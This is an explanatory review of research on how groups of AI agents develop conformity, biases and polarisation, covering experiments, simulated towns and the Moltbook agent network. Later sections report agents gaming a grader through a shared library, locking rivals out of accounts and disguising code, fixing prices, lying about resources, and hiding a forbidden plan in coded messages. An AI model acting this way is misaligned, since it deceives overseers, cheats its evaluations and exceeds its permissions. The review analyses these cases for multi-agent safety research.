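With a *β* of 2, each agent has a 1.8% chance of breaking away in a round of updates. A group of ten would have about one break every five or six rounds, which leaves plenty of time for unanimity. In a group of 1,000, about 18 agents would break away every round. The expected number of breaks per round is about one when *β* is half the natural logarithm of the group size, which is also the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for reaching agreement in a reasonable time.

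By comparing this threshold with the measured force, they estimated the largest group that could agree.

| Model | Largest group that can agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | More than 1,000 (the largest size tested) |

In one simulation, 150 Llama agents failed to agree, then split into groups by opinion. These groups kept splitting until they were small enough to stay together.

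However, the limit is on unanimity, and a group above it can still mostly agree. At 30 agents, the threshold value of *β* is 1.7, and the formula then predicts a steady state with about 96% of agents on one side. A slightly larger Llama group would therefore still have an overwhelming majority. The majority disappears only when *β* falls below 1, which happens for some models at larger sizes.

The cause of the limit is uncertain. De Marzo and colleagues attribute the weakening to the social setting and the prompt, because the models did about as well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list. Agents might instead be misreading long lists, with no change in how they respond to each other. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving agents a tally, such as 600 against 400, instead of a list. If the majority force then stayed constant as groups grew, the limit would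 be a reading problem that a developer could easily fix.

### What the news reports combined

In August 2026, news outlets reported that a thousand AI agents had started agreeing without instructions, and some added that agents adopt a majority's answer even when it is wrong or unsafe. The two findings come from different papers. The thousand agents were in an experiment by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia that *Science Advances* published that year, as Öz (2026) explains in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*. The options in that experiment were meaningless, so no answer could be wrong.

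Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, attributes the findings about wrong answers and unsafe values to two follow-up preprints. *Studi Ungkap Jawaban Agen AI Ternyata Bisa Ikut-ikutan Suara Mayoritas*, on the Indonesian news site JawaPos, relays Dolan's report but attributes the finding about wrong answers to the *Science Advances* study.

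One of the two preprints is very probably *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026), because De Marzo summarised the preprint's main claim for Öz in almost the same words as this paper's abstract.

### A majority against the model's own leaning

The follow-up used the same procedure with options that mean something. It covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration" to "cats" and "dogs". The formula needs one more term, *h*, for the model's leaning towards the first option:

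*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)) + 1]

If *β* is large enough and *h* is small enough, a group can stay on the option that its agents would otherwise reject. When *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first option 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly divided moves to that option. But if more than about 72% of the agents start on the second option, the majority outweighs the leaning, and the group settles with about 94% on the second. If the leaning is slightly stronger, with *h* at 0.3, an agent that sees an even split chooses the first option 77% of the time, and a large group settles on that option wherever it starts.

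De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of agents running Gemma 3 27B, a Google model. Groups of 50 that started evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved to self-identification. When 35 agents started on biological sex classification, some groups ended on each option, and when 45 did, nearly all groups stayed there. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended on renewable energy. On the gender question, groups running Llama 3.1 8B never got stuck on the option most of their agents started with, so the result depends on both the model and the topic.

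By this formula, Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite groups on about 60%, and GPT-5 mini groups on about 30%. The researchers checked the prediction by starting groups 95% in favour of the disfavoured option, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed with that option from those on which they returned to the favoured one.

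A temporary push can have the same effect as a lopsided start. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported the option the group disfavoured, then removed them, and the resulting shift among the 50 ordinary agents persisted. On renewable energy, the shift caused by 225 such agents wore off once they were removed.

De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes "collective misalignment", which suggests something worse than they measured. They count a group as misaligned if it ends up against its own leaning, for example by settling on dogs when it leans towards cats. They also estimated the leaning from agents that could see other agents' opinions, and this may differ from the model's answers when it is prompted alone.

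The experiment is still good evidence that a group's history can override a leaning from training. But the researchers supplied the lopsided starts and the stubborn agents. From an even start, the Gemma groups in these examples magnified the model's leaning, as the selection view would predict.

### Majorities that are wrong

When a question has a right answer, both a model's knowledge and the majority's answer can influence its response. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), a conformity benchmark, places one model among six scripted agents. In one condition, Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six agreed and 32.6% when only three did. But in another condition, Qwen2-72B's conformity rate rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when the majority fell from six agents to five.

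Soffer and colleagues, whose work on coloured groups appears in the previous section, also varied how many of the seven scripted peers were allies. The table shows how often models of different sizes conformed to the wrong answer.

| Allies among the seven peers | 2 small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | 6 medium models (7–14 billion) | 4 large models (27 billion or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
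| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, people judged the lengths of lines, and a single ally greatly reduced conformity. The small and medium models barely responded to one ally and gave up the wrong answer only when it had lost its majority or was close to losing it, which looks more like counting votes than responding to pressure.

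The larger models conformed less here, whereas in De Marzo and colleagues' original experiment the more capable models followed the majority more closely. The two results are compatible, because a capable model has grounds to ignore the others when it can answer correctly on its own, but not when it is choosing between meaningless letters. Political opinions fall somewhere between these cases. De Marzo's group expects the risk of getting stuck to grow as models become more capable, but that seems less likely on subjects where better models are also more accurate.

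Most conformity tests ask a model each question once alone and once after it sees other agents' answers. A model that gives a certain wrong answer 20% of the time when alone can give it by chance only the second time, and the test would count that as conformity. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* therefore asks each question hundreds of times and measures how the distribution of answers changes.

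The peers in both benchmarks followed scripts, so these tests measure how a model responds to a majority, but not whether agents would form a wrong majority themselves. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) examines live discussions in which groups choose cards. When agents changed their answers, they followed their peers more closely than people did. The paper classifies each switch to the majority by whether the majority's answer was better or worse than the agent's own. A single switch could turn a group's gain from discussion into a loss if the majority's answer was worse, or a loss into a gain if it was better.

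Some reports of conformity mostly reflect the prompt. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80% of agents received a private objection to a policy, a false belief about what everyone else thought, and the goal of sharing their thoughts "while fitting in". Between 55% and 65% conformed in groups of 10 to 40, with no trend by size. Since the researchers supplied the hidden disagreement and the motive for hiding it, the result is weak evidence of whether agents would hide disagreement unprompted.

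### How copying can leave a group divided

If agents can see only their neighbours, following the majority can preserve disagreement. For example, two clusters of five agents might be joined by a single link, with each agent also seeing everyone in its own cluster. If one cluster supports A and the other B, each agent at the link sees four agents who share its opinion and one who doesn't, so no agent switches. The disagreement lasts indefinitely, even though all the agents follow the same rule and none dislikes the other side.

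In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), language-model agents on a network chose colours. On one network, ChatGPT agents followed their local majority closely, yet the whole group agreed in only 18 of 30 runs. When groups of Mistral Large agents failed to agree, most agents had chosen the same colour as most of their neighbours, while a few kept switching. Allowing private messages made agreement less likely.

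The researchers supplied the network, the model already tended to follow a majority, and interaction among the agents produced the local majorities. The agents' opinions stay apart but don't move further apart, so this is division but not polarisation in the full sense.

### Conflicting results on polarisation

Early experiments on opinions had conflicting results. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (2023), Chuang, Goyal and colleagues gave agents personas and had pairs of them discuss questions such as climate change. The agents moved towards the scientifically accurate view, and their opinions fragmented only when the researchers prompted them to show confirmation bias. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), Taubenfeld and colleagues assigned agents political positions to defend, but the agents moved back towards the model's own leanings.

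Piao and colleagues (2025), by contrast, reported in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* that thousands of agents in a simulation formed opposing camps. The agents also developed their own social network, in which like-minded agents clustered together.

Differences in setup explain some of the apparent contradiction between these results. Chuang and colleagues' agents shared a leaning and couldn't avoid those who disagreed, so discussion brought their views together until the prompt made them somewhat resistant to persuasion. When agents can choose their contacts, interaction can also separate them, which can't happen in fixed pairs. All three studies used models that developers have since replaced, so later tests carry more weight.

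Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, tried to measure the contributions separately. They had two agents discuss a statement for five rounds, starting from assigned opinions between −2 (strongly disagree) and 2 (strongly agree). There were twelve statements and six models. If *xᵢ* is an agent's opinion and *xⱼ* its partner's, the main part of their formula for the agent's next change of opinion is

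*a*(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*) + *c*(*b* − *xᵢ*)

The first term is the partner's influence. The second is topic bias, a pull towards an opinion *b* that the model tends to hold on the subject. The full formula adds a tendency to agree with any statement and a pull towards the first speaker's opening position. All these effects fade over the rounds.

In this formula, the partners pull each other by equal amounts in opposite directions, which brings them together without moving their average. For example, if two agents start at −2 and 0, mutual influence alone would bring both to −1. If both finish at 1, then under the formula the shift in their average from −1 to 1 comes from the model's biases. This is an assumption, since in a real discussion one side may have the better arguments.

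Topic bias by itself explained more of the changes than any other factor in all six models. The partner's influence came second in most models, and was about as strong as topic bias, or stronger, in GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast. But these two models changed their opinions least, so discussion didn't have an especially large effect on them. Opinions usually settled after one or two exchanges, close to the model's answer when the researchers hadn't assigned it an opinion.

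Brockers and colleagues also changed the training by fine-tuning separate copies of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, using a different level of agreement for each copy. The opinion that each copy moved towards shifted in the same direction as its messages. This is direct evidence that training data can determine where a discussion ends. The fine-tuned copies also seemed to respond more to their partners, perhaps because a shared leaning no longer pulled against their assigned opinions.

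### Ten thousand small communities

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests, with about 10,000 communities, most with 32 agents. Some communities answered two-option mathematics questions, and others agreed or disagreed with political statements. For eight rounds, agents sent one another their position and one reason for it. The researchers labelled each connection friendly or unfriendly, and every agent received messages from the two kinds in separate inboxes.

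El and colleagues asked each agent five times in each round and averaged the answers to get an opinion *o* between −1 and 1. A community's average opinion can be 0 because its agents are indifferent or because they are polarised, so the researchers measured both net opinion, which is the average of *o*, and conviction, which is the average of *o*². If half the agents are at 1 and half at −1, net opinion is 0 and conviction is 1, which is polarisation. If half are at 0.2 and half at −0.2, net opinion is also 0 but conviction is 0.04, which is indifference.

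Most communities started indifferent. As their agents interacted, conviction rose and the communities moved towards consensus or polarisation. These results don't show how common polarisation is, because the researchers set the thresholds to put equal numbers of observations in each of the three categories.

They then fitted a formula for each agent's next answer:

*P*(agree) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*g* + *uF* + *vU*)))

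Here *g* is the persona's own leaning on the question, *F* is the sum of friendly neighbours' positions, *U* is the same sum for unfriendly neighbours, and *u* and *v* are the weights on *F* and *U*. The pull of friendly neighbours was stronger than the push of unfriendly ones, which favours consensus.

The formula predicted agents' next answers with 75% to 86% accuracy, giving equal weight to cases where agents changed their minds and cases where they didn't. When El and colleagues removed the neighbours from the formula, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of chance, for three of the four models and to about 60% for Gemma. Personas alone therefore can't explain when agents change their minds. The four models were small, but the formula also scored about 80% in communities that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

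This is strong evidence that interaction moves opinions, but weaker evidence that agents polarise spontaneously, because the researchers supplied both the personas' political alignments and the unfriendly connections. A fair test of spontaneous polarisation would be to make every connection friendly and measure how often communities still split. Chance also affects the outcome, since communities with identical personas, connections and questions often developed differently.

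On the mathematics questions, majorities switched from a wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse. The agents exchanged reasons as well as choices, and those with the correct answer had more influence. Agents in an information cascade can't correct each other in this way because they see only each other's choices.

On the political statements, majorities moved from left to right more often than from right to left. El and colleagues suggest that interaction may amplify biases inherited from the models, which is plausible, but the direction alone doesn't establish it. If most communities began on the left, more of them could move right than left even if left-leaning and right-leaning communities were equally likely to switch. Comparing how often each kind of community switched would help, as would repeating the test with a model fine-tuned towards different political opinions.

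### Echo chambers without a personalised feed

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a simple platform without the algorithms that choose what each user sees, which people often blame for echo chambers. Agents with personas based on American survey respondents could post, repost and follow each other. They ended up mostly following agents who shared their politics, and a few accounts attracted most of the attention.

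The agents' political differences, and so their camps, came from the personas they were given. Interaction added the pattern of connections, as agents followed some accounts and shared their posts. The model supplied assumptions about how a person with a given political identity would behave on such a platform.

That last contribution is open to an objection that Törnberg himself raised, with Barrie, against the letter game. Language models were trained on a great deal of text about partisan echo chambers, and may reproduce them because the situation resembles that text. Replacing the political identities with invented ones that have no history of conflict would test this. If agents still mainly followed their own side, training text about American politics couldn't be the reason.

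### Why agreeable models may hide disagreement

Developers train most language models to be helpful and polite, which can make groups of them look more united than the people they represent would be. Part of this apparent unity comes from how opinions are measured. Brockers and colleagues found that some models, especially Llama 3.1 8B, tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, even when the researchers reverse its meaning.

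Suppose two agents hold opinions of 1 and −1 on a statement, and a tendency to agree moves each answer halfway towards 2. They would answer 1.5 and 0.5, so both would appear to agree with the statement. If a researcher also asked about the opposite statement, reversed the sign of those answers and averaged them with the first ones, the results would be 0.5 and −0.5. These show that the agents disagree, but at only half the true size of the disagreement.

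Agreeableness can also change the discussion itself. Brockers and colleagues cite an experiment by Cau and colleagues in which one agent tried to persuade another about a philosophical puzzle, and the second tended to agree with the first. If both sides give way too easily, they reach a real agreement that more stubborn people wouldn't have reached. Copies of one model also share leanings, so they may converge even if neither persuades the other.

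Not all models show these tendencies. Qwen2.5-7B tended to disagree with statements, GPT-4o-mini and Grok showed almost no bias towards agreeing or disagreeing, and Grok agents ended their discussions about as far apart as they had started. Personas can cause the opposite error, because a model may play a partisan as more extreme than the real person. A simulation of human opinion could therefore overstate polarisation among people with strong political identities and understate it among everyone else.

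## What has been seen in larger simulations and deployed systems

Most of the agents described so far chose between a few options and remembered little. Companies now run agents that write software, browse the web and keep notes for weeks, often alongside other agents. Studies of such groups are more realistic, but their results are harder to trace to a single cause. Researchers can change one detail of the letter game and run it a thousand more times, but a simulated town that runs for two weeks is expensive to repeat, and nobody controls who takes part in a public website.

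### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of agents running the company's Claude models, including some results about preferences. When 30 agents started building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them named their copy of the code "mvp-game-loop". In several runs of a writing workshop, agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

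These are biases only in the weak sense of being preferences. Interaction probably didn't cause them, because the agents had little chance to influence each other before choosing. Similar choices can cause problems when resources are limited. In one run, agents sharing a job queue sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Another experiment tested whether groups settle on wrong answers. Four agents discussed two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to the better one. Over 400 trials per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running Claude Mythos 5, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups running the other models. If four agents voted at random, at least three would choose it 31% of the time. A single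 agent with all the facts nearly always chose it.

The bias here is a shared error. The comparison with a single agent shows that the models could judge the options, but the group differed from the single agent both in having to talk and in starting with the facts divided among its members. A vote before the discussion would separate these two effects. Most agents would presumably have voted for the worse option at that point, in which case discussion failed to correct an error that the researchers had set up.

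Anthropic also had agents make decisions using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Simply making agents trust each other more therefore wouldn't help, because an agent that trusted every scout would do worse on this task, even though doubting everyone would hurt it in the group vote.

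In an experiment on conflict, three agents running the same model each had to rewrite a program in a different language, without knowing about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon took each other's work for deliberate obstruction. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

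None of this is evidence of bias, because the researchers supplied the incompatible instructions and the agents were not favouring any group or any of several equivalent options. But the experiment separates causes fairly well, because the researchers ran the same set-up 120 times with each model. The conflict required other agents, and the model strongly affected how it ended. More capable models weren't always less aggressive, since Mythos agents often locked the others out before ending the conflict.

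Price-fixing is also not a bias, though it could harm buyers. Three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

### Cheating through a shared library

Agents that share notes can pass on a habit much faster than agents that meet in pairs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, relays an example from Google DeepMind, where a group of agents was working on 71 mathematics problems. They had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to fool the program that marked the answers. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had got the other 34 marked as solved.

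DeepMind classed 9% of the agents as exploiters, which used tricks like this one against their instructions, and 5% as converts, which hesitated before doing so. Another 24% refused to cheat and raised the alarm. The timing is good evidence that interaction spread the cheating, because agents cleared the remaining problems only after one of them had shared its discovery, but it doesn't show where the willingness to cheat came from. To find out, DeepMind could give the same library entry to agents working alone and count how many use it.

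### Ten agents in a simulated town

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI published a much longer simulation, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). It put ten agents in each of five copies of a town with over 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools. The agents kept a log of events, a diary and a record of their relationships. They could pass laws with 70% of the vote, and they died if they ran out of energy. Their instructions prohibited theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four models.

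After 15 days, the towns had little in common. Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, approving nearly everything, and committed no crimes. Grok agents committed 180 crimes, according to *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), and were all dead within four days. Gemini agents survived but kept attacking each other and burning buildings. GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, never voted and died out. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived.

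The table gives the share of actions that were assaults, thefts or arson.

| Model | Agents alive at the end, own town | Crimes, own town | Crimes, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The last two columns are the most relevant to interaction because they compare the same model when it is surrounded by different agents. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the norms of the agents around it, and suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained the Grok agents.

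The evidence for Claude is very thin. Its two agents in the mixed town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, and one agent committed all three. The drop in crime for Grok is much larger. At their rate in the all-Grok town, the three Grok agents would have committed about 105 crimes in the mixed town, and they committed 10. But the two towns differed in other ways too. The all-Grok town was collapsing, so its agents may have had more reason to steal and fight. The neighbours who supposedly restrained the Grok agents in the mixed town also included two Gemini agents responsible for 216 of its 237 crimes.

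A third Gemini agent in the same town committed only three. Its model and neighbours were the same, so the large gap must come from its role, its history or chance.

Crime counts also miss some kinds of misconduct. Claude agents told other agents that they had no credits left and needed help when the town's records showed otherwise. The researchers confirmed 18 such cases in the Claude town, the most in any town, compared with four in the Grok town. But the Grok agents lived for only four days, so the daily rates were similar, at about 1.2 cases in the Claude town and 1 in the Grok town.

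### Why so few runs cannot rule out chance

Each town of ten agents counts as a single observation because the agents' results aren't independent. If one starts a fight, the others respond. If every town had a 40% chance of dying out, whichever model it used, exactly two of the four would die out, as they did here, about 35% of the time.

Even a few repeated runs would make chance a less plausible explanation. If the researchers ran each model three times, the probability that all three runs ended the same way for every model would be less than 1% under the same assumption. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each set-up several times and that the broad outcomes were consistent. However, their figures come from one representative run per town, and they make no causal claims about the models. Their statement about repeated runs is reasonable evidence that the model affects whether a town survives,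 but much weaker evidence for the small differences between the single-model towns and the mixed one.

Even many runs of the study wouldn't separate the effects of training from those of interaction, because no agent lived alone. A Grok agent living by itself for 15 days might also run out of energy or set fire to buildings. Running each agent in its own empty town would show how much of the behaviour depends on interaction with other agents.

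### A second set of towns

Emergence released a follow-up experiment in September 2026, with newer models and staged crises. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists eight towns over 16 days, seven with one model each and one mixed. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, counts seven, perhaps leaving out the mixed one. The Grok town again ended on the fourth day, even with a newer version of the model, which makes chance a less likely explanation of the first collapse.

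The crises included phishing attacks and misinformation. According to Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация*, one was a false claim that human lawmakers were about to shut down the agents' world. Barkley reports that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their number. This resembles the conformity found in smaller experiments. However, the researchers introduced the crises, so the result shows how agents respond to pressure, not how often they face it.

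The towns' private vocabulary is more closely related to what the letter game studied. La Nación describes one agent that kept repeating "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no action would go unpunished. Other agents adopted the phrase, and it appeared almost 5,000 times. Claude agents used "name-first" to mean taking responsibility for a claim, and GPT-5.5 agents used "clean null" to mean a verified absence of any signal.

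These phrases look like conventions, and asking a single model a few hundred test questions would probably not have predicted them. But only one town per model has been published, so nobody can tell whether the phrases came from collective bias or symmetry breaking. The mixed town, whose agents used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check, could be more informative. If agents running models from several developers used the phrase, they probably picked it up from each other, since those models were trained differently.

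The researchers couldn't understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT-5.5 town and over 40% in the Claude town. In the Qwen and Mistral towns, the figure was nearly always below 5%. A person who had missed two weeks of conversation would also struggle with the jargon, so these figures don't by themselves show that the agents meant to hide anything. Actualno relays a better example of concealment, in which Claude agents forbidden to contact outsiders stopped using the word "contact" and pursued the plan in coded messages.

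### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, is far larger than any of these towns. It works much like Reddit, but only AI agents may post, and people are supposed to watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Many of the agents also work elsewhere as assistants or coding tools.

*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 AI agents for a month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, and they adopted and enforced the norms of particular communities. Their behavior matched their declared personas only weakly, and they seldom had real conversations. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) also found that agents show many of the statistical regularities of human communities.

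Culture arising from interaction is one of at least three possible explanations for this. Another is that the agents are imitating their training data. Language models have learned from a great deal of forum text, so an agent that posts on a site like Reddit may imitate Reddit users without learning anything from the other agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that Moltbook may superficially copy human online behaviour without sustained exchange.

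The other explanation is that people wrote or requested the posts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats Moltbook as a society with no human users in the loop. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) challenges that assumption and tries to detect human involvement from the timing of posts. Agents left to themselves wake on a schedule, for example every four hours, while a person can prompt one at any moment. The method uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average:

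CoV = *σ* / *μ*

An agent that posts after gaps of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours has a CoV of about 0.09. One that posts after gaps of 0.2, 9, 0.3 and 6.5 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of about 0.96. The paper treats values below 0.5 as a sign of automatic posting.

The timing of posts can show which ones a schedule triggered, but not who decided what they said. An owner who tells an agent to promote a religion or complain about humans will get regular, automatic posts on that theme. Timing therefore gives at best a lower limit on human influence, and even that holds only if humans did prompt the agents that posted irregularly.

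Moltbook is weak evidence about either source of bias because researchers don't control the agents' models, instructions or contacts. The most promising finding is that norms differ between communities, which a single forum style shared by all models can't explain. But the differences could also arise because communities attract different agents and discuss different subjects. A better test would be to create new agents with identical instructions, assign them to communities at random and see whether their posts come to differ.

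### Decisions about loans, jobs and treatment

The most direct evidence of harm to people would come from groups of agents that decide who gets a loan, a job or urgent medical care. Neither Anthropic's experiments nor the simulated towns provide that evidence. Some of Anthropic's group votes concerned hiring, but they were scored on whether the group found the better option, not on whether equally good candidates of different races or sexes had the same chance.

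Wang, Shen and Thaler found in their hiring study that single models already differ in how they treat such candidates. A panel of agents may not show the same bias as its members, because voting alone can change it. The table uses invented approval rates for equally qualified applicants from two groups to show the effect of a majority vote among three agents that decide independently. If *p* is the chance that one agent approves, the panel approves with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

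| Lone agent, first group | Lone agent, second group | Gap (points) | Panel, first group | Panel, second group | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 10 | 64.8% | 50.0% | 14.8 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 97.2% | 89.6% | 7.6 |

The same individual bias grows in one case and shrinks in the other, even though the agents never communicate. If the agents were so similar that they always agreed about each applicant, the gap would stay at 10 points in both cases.

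A study that compared only lone agents with a panel that talks would therefore mistake effects of the voting rule for effects of interaction. It would also need a panel that votes without talking, so that the difference between the two panels would show the contribution of discussion. Researchers would also have to swap the applicants' names or other signs of group membership while keeping their qualifications the same, and repeat the process many times.

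Discussion could narrow the gap if an agent pointed out that a colleague had judged two similar applicants differently. It could also widen the gap if the first speaker expressed a slight doubt about one applicant and the others repeated it. Anthropic's result on hidden facts gives some reason to worry about the second case, since most groups failed to act on information that only one member had.

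### When interaction becomes training

In nearly all these studies, agents' weights stayed fixed and only their memories changed, so researchers could at least tell which effects came before the interaction. This is becoming harder because developers collect training text from the web, where agents now write posts, code and reviews. Emergence has also published the logs of its towns.

Imagine that human text contains Q and M equally often in some kind of arbitrary choice, and that a share *s* of the next model's training text on such choices comes from groups that had settled on M. If the model simply learns the frequencies, its chance of choosing M is

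0.5(1 − *s*) + *s* = 0.5 + 0.5*s*

With *s* at 10%, the new model chooses M 55% of the time before it has interacted with another agent. Someone who tested it alone would correctly say that the bias came from training data, but the bias would have entered that data through earlier interaction among agents.

Laboratory work supports both steps. Groups of agents settle on biased conventions, and *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* measured amplification when models trained on their predecessors' output. That experiment didn't use conversations among agents, so it shows that the second step is possible, but not that the full loop occurs in a deployed system.

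Models can also learn directly from interacting with other agents. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that groups coordinated by elaborate prompts are unlikely to last, and that developers will train agents to cooperate. The boat-race experiment described earlier measured this kind of learning on a small scale. Learners that trained with partners from skewed communities later chose new partners partly by colour. Those partners followed fixed programs. If every agent were learning at once, each agent's behaviour would be part of the others' training data, and it would make little sense to ask whether a bias came from the data or the interaction.

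Developers could keep some of the distinction between bias from training data and bias from interaction by recording which training text came from agents. They could then train two small models, one with that text and one without, and compare the models alone and in groups.

### What testing groups would involve

Safety tests usually examine one model at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group. One of its cases is the OpenAI agents that coordinated to hack another company. That incident wasn't about bias, but testing for bias has the same gap. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists conformity, where agents reinforce each other's errors, and monoculture, where similar models share the same weaknesses, among the main ways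 groups of agents fail. Tests need to distinguish the two, because mixing in other models might reduce monoculture without reducing conformity.

This is feasible for a small group with a fixed job. A company could run its hiring agents individually, as a panel without discussion and as a panel with discussion, then vary the group size, speaking order and mix of models. It could also copy the memories that agents build up over a month of work into fresh agents and test those agents for bias. This would catch preferences that don't appear when agents start with an empty memory, although agents with long diaries have far too many possible memories to list.

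The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. To be 95% confident that a harmful group outcome happens less than 5% of the time, a tester needs 59 runs in a row without it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That is easy for a panel that decides in minutes, but for towns like Emergence's it would mean 59 simulations of 15 days each.

Akkil and colleagues think shorter runs might help predict longer ones, because the towns' crime totals had clearly separated within the first week. But crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off, so extending the early trend would have predicted far too much crime.

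Agents from different companies are even harder to test, because no single company can run the whole group in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for this situation, prepared for the Australian government. Akkil and colleagues recommend testing models in mixtures like those in which they will be used, and blocking dangerous actions in the software instead of relying on agents to avoid them. Such blocks suit theft or arson, which a program can recognise from a single action. Bias in lending or hiring appears only across many decisions, each of which may look reasonable, so someone would have to keep comparing the group's results for different kinds of applicants after the agents are deployed.
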